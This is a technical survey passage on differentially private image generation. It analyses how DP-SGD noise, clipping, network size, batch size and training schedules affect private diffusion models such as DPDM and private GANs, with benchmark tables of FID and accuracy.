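Dockhorn and colleagues saw a similar loss in their own tests of DPDM. Going from 32×32 to 64×64 faces at ε = 10 raised the FID from 21.1 to 78.3. Their network grew from 1.80 to 2.00 million parameters, which increases the norm of the noise vector by only about 5%. They describe the 64×64 faces as somewhat distorted but still recognisable.

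Gong and colleagues suggest that large images contain more complex structure, so the network needs more precise gradients to learn it. The same noise would then hide more of what the network has to learn. Fine detail may also take more training steps, which the privacy budget limits. Even without privacy constraints, the network's 3.8 million parameters may be too few for large images. The pretrained generator that Private Evolution uses for images up to 64×64 has about 270 million.

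PrivImage uses the same network as DPDM and also trains it with DP-SGD, but first pretrains it on public images chosen to resemble the private ones. At 64×64 it reaches an FID of 23.6, compared with DPDM's 106.7. The small network can therefore produce reasonable faces at that size, so DPDM's failure there must come largely from having to learn everything in a few thousand noisy steps. At 128×128 PrivImage fails too, so the network may well be too small for that resolution.

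The benchmark has no generator trained without privacy at any of the three resolutions, so it is unclear how much of the increase in FID is due to privacy. Private Evolution is a partial substitute for this missing baseline because it doesn't use DP-SGD. Its FID still more than doubles from 64×64 to 128×128, but it also switches to a different pretrained generator at the larger size.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without noise in *From Easy to Hard++*, but only on images of at most 32×32 pixels. They trained a diffusion model of the benchmark's standard size with their method FETA-Pro, which starts with simplified, noisy versions of the private data and then applies DP-SGD. On CelebA, the FID was 20.0 at ε = 10 and 7.0 without noise.

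FID may also behave differently at different resolutions. In an extreme example from MNIST, DP-LDM had an FID of 99.1 on the original 28×28 digits, but 13.4 at the same privacy budget when Gong and colleagues enlarged them to 32×32. Classifiers trained on the 28×28 images were already 95.5% accurate. The accuracy figures for CelebA are therefore a useful check, and they also fall steeply.

### Network size

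Larger networks should in theory suffer more from the noise, since it grows with √d. Gong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, with diffusion models of 3.8 to 80 million parameters and GANs of 3.8 to 19.4 million. They found that larger networks do not always do better in either family. They report exact accuracies for PrivImage at two batch sizes.

| Parameters | Accuracy with batches of 4,096 | Accuracy with batches of 16,384 |
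|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| 11.1 million | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| 19.6 million | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 44.2 million | 79.5% | 79.5% |

They point to the drop from 78.2% to 76.0% as a sign that the extra noise in a larger network can outweigh its greater capacity. This is weak evidence, because the largest network has the highest accuracy at both batch sizes even though its noise vector is about 3.4 times as long as the smallest network's. The drop at 19.6 million parameters is also not much bigger than the variation between classifier runs. For DP-LDM on the same dataset and at the same ε, accuracy rose by 1.7 points between two evaluations when it should have stayed level or fallen.

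The benchmark also concludes that larger networks benefit more from larger batches. This conclusion is based mostly on the same entry, where the larger batch adds 2.8 points, while at 44.2 million parameters it adds nothing.

In DPDM, however, smaller networks did better. Dockhorn and colleagues contrast this with private classifiers, where larger networks sometimes do better, but they give no scores for their own larger networks, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also had a practical reason to keep their networks small, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every image, and with their software, peak memory grew with the square of the batch size. Their main models have fewer than two million parameters, while the best non-private model for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million.

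DPDM's original network, with about 1.8 million parameters, also had a better published FID on CIFAR-10 than the benchmark's version, with 3.8 million. But the original was trained for 500 passes through the data and the benchmark's version for only about 167, so the difference in FID may have nothing to do with network size.

Pretraining could explain why the two sets of findings differ. Li and colleagues argue that noise in most directions does little harm, but their argument applies best to fine-tuning, which PrivImage uses and DPDM does not. Neither set of experiments measured the gradients, so this explanation is a guess. A direct test would train several sizes of the same diffusion model from scratch, with repeated runs and a noise-free version of each size.

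### Privacy level

ε has a much clearer effect than network size. The table shows the DPDM results that Dockhorn and colleagues report. The third column gives the length of the noise in one step as a multiple of the largest possible signal, calculated as σ√d/B for their network of 1.75 million parameters and batches of 4,096 images.

| ε | Noise multiplier σ | Noise ÷ largest signal, per step | FID on MNIST | FID on Fashion-MNIST |
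|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.49 | 0.8 | 5.01 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 5.9 | 23.4 | 37.8 |
| 0.2 | 82.5 | 27 | 61.9 | 78.4 |

Lowering ε from 10 to 1 makes the noise vector about seven times as long, not ten times as the simple formula predicts, because that formula underestimates the noise needed when σ is small, as explained earlier. Over the same range, FID rises almost fivefold on MNIST and doubles on Fashion-MNIST.

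The digits remain useful at much stricter privacy levels than their FID suggests. With the sampling procedure set to favour accuracy, a small convolutional classifier trained on the synthetic digits recognises 98.1% of real ones at ε = 10, 95.3% at ε = 1 and 86.3% at ε = 0.2. Even at ε = 0.2, the gradients averaged over many steps carry a usable signal. Averaging over the run's roughly 4,400 steps would reduce the noise-to-signal ratio from 27 to about 0.4 if the signal stayed at its maximum length and never changed direction.

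Generated images are worse for more difficult datasets, even at a similar noise ratio. For 32×32 faces, DPDM's settings give a ratio of about 0.9 at ε = 10 and 5.8 at ε = 1. These ratios are close to those for MNIST, and training takes several times as many steps, yet the FID is higher, at 21.1 for ε = 10 and 71.8 for ε = 1.

Noise does not cause all of that gap. In the noise-free runs of Gong and colleagues, the FID was 1.1 on MNIST and 7.0 on CelebA, about six times as high for faces as for digits. Adding the noise for ε = 10 raised these scores to 2.5 and 20.0. The FID also rose from 5.7 to 11.6 on Fashion-MNIST and from 6.6 to 20.3 on Camelyon, so it roughly doubled or tripled on all four datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points, and by only 0.1 on CelebA. The comparison leaves out CIFAR-10, where private training from scratch does much worse.

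The same paper also gives DPDM's FID under the benchmark's conditions. Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 10 to ε = 1 raised FID from 28.8 to 153.9 on CelebA, from 29.2 to 111.9 on Camelyon, and from 110.1 to 206.4 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is the smallest in proportion only because the images were already poor at ε = 10.

The formula also predicts that small datasets suffer more, but the accuracies in DPImageBench support this only in part. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1, DPDM's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.8% on EuroSAT, the smallest dataset, and rose slightly from 79.5% to 80.6% on Camelyon, the largest. However, accuracy on CelebA, the second largest, fell by 17.3 points, twice as much as on the much smaller MNIST. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

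Dockhorn and colleagues trained the same network at ε = 10 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet shrunk to 32×32. ImageNet is far more varied, with 1,000 classes instead of ten, but it has about 25 times as many images. The ImageNet model had the better FID, 61.3 compared with 97.7 for the CIFAR-10 model. Neither model produced clear objects, though both captured the general colours and textures.

### Lost variety

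Precision and recall give a rough idea of whether a privately trained model's images are unrealistic or merely too similar to one another. The table lists the scores Gong and colleagues report for DPDM at ε = 10, ordered by recall.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63 | 0.73 | 4.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.38 | 17.1 |
| Camelyon | 0.74 | 0.29 | 29.2 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.15 | 28.8 |
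| EuroSAT | 0.61 | 0.10 | 168.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 110.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 130.2 |

DPDM's precision hardly changes across datasets, but its recall drops from 0.73 to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, 59% of its generated images are close to a real photograph, but only 4% of the real photographs have a generated image close to them, so the model reproduces very little of the variety in the real data.

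Poor images can count toward precision, so DPDM's score of 0.59 does not mean that 59% of its images look right. On CIFAR-100, GS-WGAN has a precision of 0.44, even though its FID is 246.4 and a classifier trained on its images reaches only 1.6% accuracy. A blurry image can probably count as a match by landing near a few real images that have little detail. DPDM's low recall is therefore more informative than its precision.

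The low variety of DPDM's images, measured by recall, must come from training from scratch under the privacy budget rather than from the small network. PDP-Diffusion uses the same network with DP-SGD at the same ε, and after public pretraining it has a recall of 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The benchmark cannot show whether the noise, the clipping or the small number of steps lowers recall most, because none of its experiments removes one of them while keeping the others.

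Clipping should hurt rare kinds of image most, but these scores do not measure that, since recall counts all real images equally. Dockhorn and colleagues come closest to testing it by reporting MNIST results for each digit. As they lowered ε, downstream accuracy fell by a similar amount for most digits, and they conclude that their model covers all ten well even under strong privacy. But MNIST has roughly the same number of images of each digit, so none of the digits is rare.

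## Noise in GAN training and the balance between discriminator and generator

DPDM captures little of the variety in harder datasets, and private GANs capture even less. Gong and colleagues measured lower recall for DPGAN than for DPDM at ε = 10 on all seven datasets in their benchmark. On MNIST, recall was 0.22 for DPGAN and 0.73 for DPDM. Clipping and noise affect both kinds of model, but GANs have an additional weakness because DP-SGD adds noise to only one of the two networks they train against each other.

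### One-sided noise

Only the discriminator takes real images as input, so DP-SGD needs to clip its gradients and add noise to them, but not to the generator's. Adding noise to the generator's gradients would lower image quality without strengthening the privacy guarantee. According to Sebag and colleagues, this separation of the generator from the private data is key to the relative robustness of GANs under differential privacy.

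The separation has a cost, because a GAN works only if its discriminator keeps up with its generator. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real and p_gen are the probability densities of x among real and generated images. Suppose that sevens make up 10% of the real digits but 50% of the generated ones, and otherwise look the same. The best discriminator gives them a score of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the generator produces almost no sixes, a convincing six scores close to 1. The generator's updates raise its scores, so it will produce fewer sevens and more sixes. This correction keeps the generated images varied.

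Noise slows the discriminator's learning but not the generator's. An out-of-date discriminator still gives high scores to images that the generator already produces too often, so the generator's next update makes them even more common. The result is mode collapse, where a GAN produces only a few kinds of image, or slight variations of a single one.

*Generative Adversarial Nets*, the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) argues that early DPGANs failed largely because their designers overlooked this warning. The designers copied their training schedules from ordinary GANs, with one or five discriminator steps for each generator step, even though the noise had made each discriminator step much less effective.

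### More discriminator steps

Bie and colleagues started from a small convolutional GAN that works well on MNIST without privacy, and trained it as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of about 128 real images and generate 128 more.
2. Compute the discriminator's gradient for each image, clip it to length C = 1 and sum the results.
3. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 1, divide by 256 and update the discriminator.
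4. After a fixed number of discriminator steps, update the generator once, using the discriminator's scores for a new batch of generated images, without clipping or noise.

Only the discriminator steps use up privacy budget, and at ε = 10 the budget allows 450,000 of them. Taking more discriminator steps per generator step therefore reduces the number of generator updates but leaves the total number of noisy discriminator steps unchanged. The table shows the effect on MNIST, averaged over three runs.

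| Discriminator steps per generator step | Generator steps in total | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 205.3 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 103.4 |
| 50 | 9,000 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 21.0 |
| 200 | 2,250 | 26.6 |

Increasing the number of steps from 1 to 50 also raised downstream accuracy from 40.3% to 93.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the best setting was about 100 steps, which gave an FID of 85.9 and an accuracy of 71.7%.

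The size of the noise may explain why the change has such a large effect. The discriminator has 1.72 million parameters, so the noise vector in one step is √1,720,000 / 256 ≈ 5.1 times as long as the largest possible signal. If the generator changes after every step, the discriminator has to classify new generated images before the noise can cancel out. Over 50 steps with a fixed generator, the ratio of accumulated noise to accumulated signal would fall to about 0.7. This assumes a steady signal of maximum length, so the real ratio is higher.

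Taking too many discriminator steps per generator update hurts training because the generator gets too few updates. With 200 discriminator steps per update, the generator had only 2,250 updates before the privacy budget ran out, too few to converge. The non-private version of the same GAN took 45,000 generator updates.

The runs with 10 discriminator steps also had 45,000 generator updates, but they did best early on. After 50,000 discriminator steps, when they had used a budget of only ε ≈ 2.85, their images were better than those from any other setting at the same stage. The images then got worse, so most of the privacy budget went into steps that harmed the generator. By 150,000 steps, many of the generated sixes and sevens were slight variations of the same image.

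*Private Post-GAN Boosting* (2020), by Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork, reported that private GANs can produce their best images before training ends. It therefore combines generators saved at different points in training instead of using only the last one. The entire sequence of discriminators is private, so every saved generator counts as post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Picking the best generator by comparing generated images with real ones would still use some privacy budget.

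### Testing the explanation

Bie and colleagues tested whether a weak discriminator was the cause by measuring how often it could tell real images from generated ones just before each generator step. Without privacy, its accuracy settled at around 60%. With noise and one discriminator step per generator step, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at the very start of training and never recovered.

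Taking more discriminator steps per generator update made the discriminator more accurate early in training. With 10 steps, its accuracy fell below 50% after 5,000 generator updates, which is when the images were at their best. With 50 steps, its accuracy fell below 50% after about 5,000 updates too, but by then the run had used more than half of its discriminator steps. In both cases, the images improved little or got worse afterwards.

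These measurements do not prove the explanation, because a perfect generator would also leave discriminator accuracy at chance. Runs with fewer discriminator steps include many more generator updates, which could itself be the problem.

A second experiment rules out that possibility. Bie and colleagues trained a GAN without privacy, saved it after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 generator steps, and restarted training from each point for another 1,000 generator steps, so all the restarted runs made the same number of generator updates. When noise was added, runs with few discriminator steps per generator step had a less accurate discriminator and produced worse images, while runs with 50 kept the discriminator's accuracy close to that of the non-private run and the images kept improving. The runs with 50 steps made many more noisy queries, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does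 not compare settings at equal privacy.

Other ways of strengthening the discriminator worked less well. With one discriminator step per generator step, lowering σ gave an FID of 127.1 at best, because with less noise per step the privacy budget allows far fewer steps, only 360 at σ = 0.4. Raising the discriminator's learning rate by a factor of 5 to 50 gave FIDs between 228 and 252, worse than leaving it unchanged. A higher learning rate increases the noise along with the signal, so it does not improve the ratio of signal to noise.

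The size of the discriminator made little difference. Bie and colleagues varied it from 0.44 to 3.86 million parameters, which roughly triples the norm of the noise vector, and the largest version did slightly better, if anything. This is further evidence that the √d formula overstates the harm from adding parameters, at least for small networks on an easy dataset.

Extra discriminator steps help a private GAN because they make up for the noise. In the non-private GAN, however, taking 10 steps instead of one, with the same number of generator updates, worsened FID from 3.4 to 8.3 and lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 91.3%.

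### When noise reduces collapse

When the dataset is very small, noise can make a GAN's images more varied. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN on 100 MNIST images, ten of each digit. Without noise, it suffered severe mode collapse. With σ between 0.1 and 0.3, it covered more of the variety in the data, and downstream accuracy rose from about 40% to 50%. FID still got worse, rising from 50.0 without noise to 92.3 at σ = 0.3.

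Arroyo Galende and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the discriminator from overfitting to individual images. A discriminator that has memorised 100 images of digits can reject everything else, so the generator learns little from its feedback. Noise therefore helps when the discriminator is too strong for its generator, but hurts when the discriminator is already too weak.

The result is weak evidence about private training in practice. The researchers estimated privacy leakage by experiment instead of calculating a formal privacy budget, and such low noise on so few images would probably give a very weak guarantee. In the experiments of Bie and colleagues, which used 60,000 images and σ = 1, the discriminator is far from memorising the data.

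### Larger batches and an adaptive schedule

Larger batches also strengthen the discriminator, because they reduce the noise relative to the signal in each step. Bie and colleagues tried batches of 512 and 2,048 real images as well as 128, and searched again for the best σ and number of discriminator steps at each size.

At ε = 10 on MNIST, batches of 2,048 worked best, improving FID from 18.5 to 13.2 and accuracy from 93.0% to 94.0%. The best run used σ = 5.6, which made the noise about 1.8 times as long as the largest possible signal, down from 5.1 times. It needed only 20 discriminator steps per generator step but took almost 17 hours on one graphics card, compared with 6 hours for the smaller batches. In the non-private GAN, the same increase in batch size only improved FID from 3.4 to 3.2, so most of the gain in the private GAN probably came from the lower noise ratio.

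Bie and colleagues conclude that larger batches help at both privacy levels they tested, but their results at ε = 1 are mixed. On MNIST, the best large-batch setting had an average FID of 106.2, compared with 111.1 for the small batches, but that difference is negligible given the standard deviation of 64 over three runs. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose by 2.3 points but FID became slightly worse.

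A fixed number of discriminator steps is also wasteful. A few steps are enough early in training, when the generated images are easy to recognise, but more are necessary as the generator improves. Bie and colleagues therefore increase the number during training. They start with one discriminator step per generator step and track a moving average of the discriminator's accuracy. When the average falls to a chosen threshold, 60% or 70%, they move to the next number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. They then wait at least 200 generator steps before increasing the number again, so that the average has time to reflect the change.

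The schedule uses the discriminator's accuracy on generated images only, because measuring accuracy on real images would use privacy budget, whereas measuring it on generated images is post-processing. This measure is imperfect, since a discriminator that labeled every image fake would score 100%, but it worked well in the experiments.

The schedule helped most at ε = 1. With the same batch size, noise and number of discriminator steps as the best fixed setting, it cut the FID on MNIST from 106.2 to 52.6 and raised accuracy from 67.5% to 81.3%. At ε = 10, FID improved only from 13.2 to 12.8 and accuracy from 94.0% to 95.1%. The schedule also removes the need to search for the best number of steps, which varied a lot with the batch size and σ.

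Every training run on private data uses up privacy budget. Bie and colleagues report their best settings without counting the budget used to find them, as is common in this field. They did reuse their MNIST settings on Fashion-MNIST without further tuning, which is some evidence that the settings carry over to other data.

### How much quality is still lost

The table compares the best private GANs of Bie and colleagues with the same GANs trained without noise. The CelebA images are shrunk to 32×32, and Bie and colleagues did not test this dataset at ε = 1.

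| Dataset | FID, no privacy | FID, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 12.8 | 52.6 | 97.0% | 95.1% | 81.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.5 | 62.3 | 126.4 | 79.5% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 30.0 | 170.8 | – | 92.0% | 82.4% | – |

At ε = 10, private training nearly quadruples the FID on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and raises it nearly sixfold on CelebA. The private GANs were still much better than earlier ones. On MNIST, the best earlier results that Bie and colleagues found for private GANs were an FID of 61.3, from GS-WGAN, and an accuracy of 80.9%, from G-PATE. Both methods, like the later DataLens, departed from the plain DPGAN by changing how the noise enters training. Tuning only the number of discriminator steps let the plain DPGAN beat all three on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

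DPDM, a diffusion model that appeared at about the same time, did better than the private GANs, with an FID of 5.0 on MNIST and 21.1 on CelebA at ε = 10. Its CelebA score also beats the 30.0 that the GAN of Bie and colleagues achieved without any noise, so part of DPDM's lead over private GANs comes from the type of model and not from privacy. But GANs took much less compute to train. The best private GAN for MNIST took about 7.5 hours on one graphics card, while DPDM's best MNIST models took a full day on eight cards.

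### Private GANs in recent comparisons

*From Easy to Hard++* (Gong et al.) compares DPGAN and DPDM under the same conditions, on images of 32×32 pixels or smaller. The table gives both models' FIDs.

| Dataset | DPGAN, ε = 10 | DPDM, ε = 10 | DPGAN, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.3 | 4.4 | 57.0 | 36.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.9 | 17.1 | 74.8 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 138.7 | 110.1 | 187.5 | 206.4 |
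| CelebA | 31.7 | 28.8 | 112.5 | 153.9 |
| Camelyon | 66.9 | 29.2 | 132.2 | 111.9 |

DPDM has the better FID on every dataset at ε = 10, although the gap on CelebA is small. At ε = 1, DPGAN is ahead on CelebA and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images are very poor from both models, but the lead on CelebA is larger, and accuracy agrees with it, at 77.9% for DPGAN and 74.5% for DPDM. DPGAN also has the higher accuracy on MNIST and Camelyon at ε = 1. (The paper gives DPDM's FID on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1 as 53.5 in another place, which would still be better than DPGAN's.)

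Unstable training may limit DPGAN more than noise does on some of these datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, its FID and accuracy were slightly worse at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, and on Camelyon its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.6% as the privacy budget grew. If noise were the main problem, a tenfold larger budget should have helped. Gong and colleagues also found DPDM more stable than DPGAN during training.

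It is also unclear how well this DPGAN represents what private GANs can do. Gong and colleagues started from code for the original 2018 method and replaced its network with BigGAN, a stronger design. This may explain why their DPGAN has an FID of 31.7 on CelebA, far better than Bie and colleagues' 170.8, although the two teams' scores are not strictly comparable. On MNIST, though, the DPGAN's FID of 30.3 is worse than Bie and colleagues' 12.8.

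The benchmark's training schedule is also too short for many extra discriminator steps. On MNIST, it allows 2,196 noisy steps with batches of 4,096 images, while the best run of Bie and colleagues took 174,000 steps with batches of 512. At 50 discriminator steps per generator step, the benchmark would allow about 44 generator updates. Batches of 4,096 need fewer discriminator steps per generator step, but the best ratio for this schedule is unknown.

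Ponomareva and colleagues, including Bie, concluded in a 2026 survey that private GANs are still well behind the best non-private GANs in realism, variety and resolution, especially at low ε. They note that private diffusion models often do better, particularly after pretraining on public data. In the benchmark of Gong and colleagues, this pretraining consistently improved the diffusion models but had mixed effects on the GANs.

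## Noise in diffusion training: averaging, timestep choice and sampling

A diffusion model has only one network, so DP-SGD noise can't upset a balance between two networks as it does in a private GAN. But the model still receives the full noise, and its loss is already random before that noise is added. To cope with both, Dockhorn and colleagues changed how DPDM averages its loss, which diffusion noise levels it trains on most, and how it generates images.

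### Why diffusion models tolerate the noise better

A diffusion model learns by regression on targets that stay the same throughout training, so later steps can correct the errors a bad step introduces. A GAN's discriminator has no such fixed target because the generated images keep changing.

The denoiser also has an easier function to learn than a GAN's generator, because each run has to improve the image only slightly, while the generator has to produce the whole image at once. Dockhorn and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional points grouped in nine clusters. They trained a diffusion model and a GAN with about 265,000 parameters each and measured how sharply each network's output changed with its input. The denoiser was much smoother than the GAN's generator, and also smoother than the diffusion model's full 100-step sampling process. Smoother functions generally need smaller networks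 and less training, which helps when the privacy budget limits the number of training steps.

This evidence is indirect, because neither model in the experiment was trained with DP-SGD and two-dimensional points are far simpler than images. Running the denoiser repeatedly also has a drawback, since a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

### A loss that is itself random

DPDM's network D estimates the clean image instead of the noise, which is equivalent, because either one can be subtracted from the noisy image to get the other. For a training image x, each training step picks a diffusion noise level s and adds Gaussian noise n with that standard deviation to the pixels. The loss is

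λ(s) · ‖D(x + n, s) − x‖²,

where λ(s) sets how much each level counts. The same image can give very different gradients depending on s and n. A low s asks the network to clean up fine texture, and a high s asks it to guess the overall shape from almost nothing.

Ordinary training uses one random draw of s and n per image and relies on hundreds of thousands of steps to average out the randomness. It usually also keeps a running average of the parameters and generates images from that. DPDM also keeps a running average, which uses no extra privacy budget because it is post-processing. But its MNIST run has only about 4,400 steps.

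The diffusion noise hides the image from the network but does not make training private, because the loss still compares the output with the clean original. Dockhorn and colleagues found a related mistake in DPGEN, an earlier method that claimed differential privacy. DPGEN randomly swapped training targets but chose the replacements from the private images, so anyone who saw the result could rule out every dataset that lacked those images.

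### Noise multiplicity

DPDM's main change to training is noise multiplicity. For each image in the batch, it draws K pairs of noise level and noise, and uses the average loss

(1/K) Σₖ λ(sₖ) · ‖D(x + nₖ, sₖ) − x‖².

DP-SGD then computes one gradient from this average and clips it to length C. Adding or removing the image still changes the gradient sum by at most C, whatever K is, so the same σ gives the same guarantee. If DP-SGD instead treated the K noisy copies as separate training examples and clipped each gradient to C, one image could change the sum by KC, and the privacy noise would have to be K times as large.

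Dockhorn and colleagues prove that the variance of the loss for a given image falls as 1/K, the standard result for an average of K independent draws. The typical random error therefore falls as 1/√K. They also recomputed the gradient for one MNIST image 1,000 times at each value of K and found that its variance dropped as expected. Averaging reduces only the randomness that comes from s and n, not the differences between images or the privacy noise.

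DPDM already averages over about 4,096 images per step on MNIST, so reducing the error from the random choice of images, noise levels and diffusion noise would seem to matter little. Since no clipped gradient is longer than C, this error in the batch average is typically at most C/√4,096, or about 0.016C. The privacy noise at ε = 1 has length 5.9C. Even if only 100 directions mattered, as in the language-model experiment of Li and colleagues, the privacy noise within them would be about 0.045C long, which is still larger than the sampling error.

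The benefit more likely comes from clipping. Suppose the useful part of an image's gradient, which stays the same across draws, has length C, and a single draw adds a random part of length 3C at right angles to it. The total length is about 3.2C, so clipping to length C leaves only 0.32C of the useful part. Averaging 32 draws shrinks the random part to 0.53C, and clipping then leaves 0.88C of the useful part. That is almost three times as much as with one draw, with the same amount of privacy noise.

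The table shows the results at ε = 1.

| Draws per image, K | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% | 61.1 | 77.0% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 | 77.4% |
| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 | 78.8% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |

On MNIST, 32 draws cut the FID by more than half. On Fashion-MNIST the gain is much smaller, and most of it comes from the second draw. The results level off around K = 32. This fits the example above, where going from 32 to 128 draws would raise the useful part only from 0.88C to 0.97C.

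Computing time grows in proportion to K because the network has to process every noisy copy. DPDM's MNIST run makes 300 passes through 60,000 images, so the network processes 576 million noisy images at K = 32, compared with 18 million at K = 1. Memory use grows at least as fast as K, and its peak grew with K² in the software that Dockhorn and colleagues used. They argue that a larger K is usually worthwhile in private training, where the privacy budget runs out before the computing budget does. But they had to reduce K to 8 for ImageNet and 64×64 faces, and on ImageNet they lacked the computing resources for a larger K or longer training.

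### Averaging over altered images

Besides averaging over diffusion noise, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues randomly flip or crop each image, compute a gradient for every altered copy, and average these gradients before clipping. This technique, called augmentation multiplicity, comes from private image classification. Like noise multiplicity, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes one clipped gradient.

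They used 128 copies per image. FID on CIFAR-10 kept improving up to 256 copies, but they stopped at 128 to save computing time. DPDM's results levelled off at about 32 draws. It is unclear whether the flips and crops explain this difference, because the two experiments also used different datasets and networks, and only one started from a pretrained model.

Dockhorn and colleagues point out that altering the images changes what the model learns. Averaging over s and n gives a better estimate of the original loss, whereas averaging over crops estimates the loss for a dataset that includes cropped images. A generator trained this way may produce cropped images too, unless the network is told which alteration each copy received. The risk depends on the data, since a mirrored car still looks like a car but a mirrored 3 is not a digit. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues list flips in their published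 settings for CIFAR-10 and Camelyon, but only different timesteps for MNIST.

Using so many copies means that even a short run takes a lot of computation. Their CIFAR-10 model trains privately for only 200 steps, but each step uses a batch of 16,384 images with 128 copies of each, so the run processes about 419 million noisy images. The standard non-private run takes 800,000 steps with batches of 128 and processes about 102 million.

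### Which diffusion noise levels to train on

Private training has few steps, so it matters how they are divided among the diffusion noise levels. Dockhorn and colleagues compared four standard configurations, each combining a form of the network, a set of loss weights and a rule for drawing s. The table shows their results at ε = 0.2.

| Configuration | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
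|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-prediction | 97.8 | 84.4% | 115 | 71.8% |
| EDM | 119 | 49.2% | 93.5 | 66.6% |
| Variance exploding | 171 | 13.9% | 178 | 49.4% |
| Variance preserving | 197 | 24.2% | 146 | 51.7% |

Comparing v-prediction with EDM is useful because their networks have almost the same form and they differ mainly in how they draw the noise level s. With pixel values between −1 and 1, v-prediction draws a level above 1 about half the time and EDM about 16% of the time, though EDM's loss weights make up for some of this difference. At levels above 1, only the coarse structure of the image is visible. Ordinary training learns this structure easily, but Dockhorn and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn under strict privacy and so needs a larger share of the training steps.

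Their results support this only in part. At ε = 0.2, v-prediction has a better FID and much higher accuracy than EDM on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST its accuracy is higher but its FID is worse, perhaps because it learns shapes well enough to tell the classes apart but renders details less well. The advantage disappears with the larger privacy budget of ε = 1, where the two are almost level on MNIST (FID 34.8 for v-prediction and 34.2 for EDM) and EDM has the better FID on Fashion-MNIST (47.1 against 57.7). DPDM therefore uses v-prediction at ε = 0.2 and EDM at ε = 1 and 10.

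Ghalebikesabi and colleagues concentrate on the middle timesteps instead. Their diffusion process has 1,000 timesteps, and standard training picks one uniformly at random. The table compares uniform sampling with the shares they chose, and its last column gives the corresponding diffusion noise level s, calculated for the usual linear schedule.

| Dataset | Timesteps | Uniform share | Chosen share | Approximate s |
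|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0–200 | 20% | 5% | below 0.7 |
| MNIST | 200–800 | 60% | 90% | 0.7 to 25 |
| MNIST | 800–1,000 | 20% | 5% | above 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0–30 | 3% | 1.5% | below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30–600 | 57% | 78.5% | 0.1 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 600–1,000 | 40% | 20% | above 6 |

For CIFAR-10, training starts from a model pretrained on ImageNet. This model can already remove a little noise from a photograph and turn pure noise into something vaguely like one. Both abilities carry over to new photographs, and training with DP-SGD noise at those timesteps could even damage them. At the timesteps in between, the model determines what the picture contains, which depends on the private dataset. Attacks that test whether an image was in the training set also tend to work best at medium noise levels, which suggests that the model relies most on its particular training images there.

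The change improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 11.6 to 9.8. On MNIST, with a model trained from scratch, it raised downstream accuracy from 98.2% to 98.6%.

The two papers' recipes are more alike than their descriptions suggest, because "middle" timesteps can have a lot of noise. On MNIST, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues do 90% of training at noise levels between about 0.7 and 25. V-prediction draws from that range a little under 60% of the time, and EDM about 23%. The comparison is rough because the papers also weight their losses differently, but when training from scratch, both recipes put less emphasis on nearly clean images.

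The timestep choices in DPDM and in the work of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues differ mainly at the highest noise levels on CIFAR-10, and pretraining can explain the difference. A model without pretraining must learn coarse image structure from the private data, while a pretrained one already has much of it. The privacy levels also differ, as DPDM's emphasis on high noise appears only at ε = 0.2, whereas Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tuned their timesteps at ε = 10. Neither team tested the other's choice in its own setting.

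### Random sampling

DPDM's last change comes after training, when the model generates images. The simplest sampler is deterministic once it has its starting noise. To go from noise level s to a lower level s′, it moves the current image x part of the way towards the network's estimate of the clean image:

x_next = x − ((s − s′)/s) · (x − D(x, s)).

This sampler is called deterministic DDIM. Its stochastic version moves twice as far and then adds fresh noise w, drawn from a standard Gaussian for each pixel:

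x_next = x − 2((s − s′)/s) · (x − D(x, s)) + √(2s(s − s′)) · w.

Both samplers would produce images from the same distribution if the network were perfect and the steps were very small. When the network is imperfect, its errors build up in the deterministic sampler, while the fresh noise in the stochastic sampler moves its images back towards what an image at that noise level should look like.

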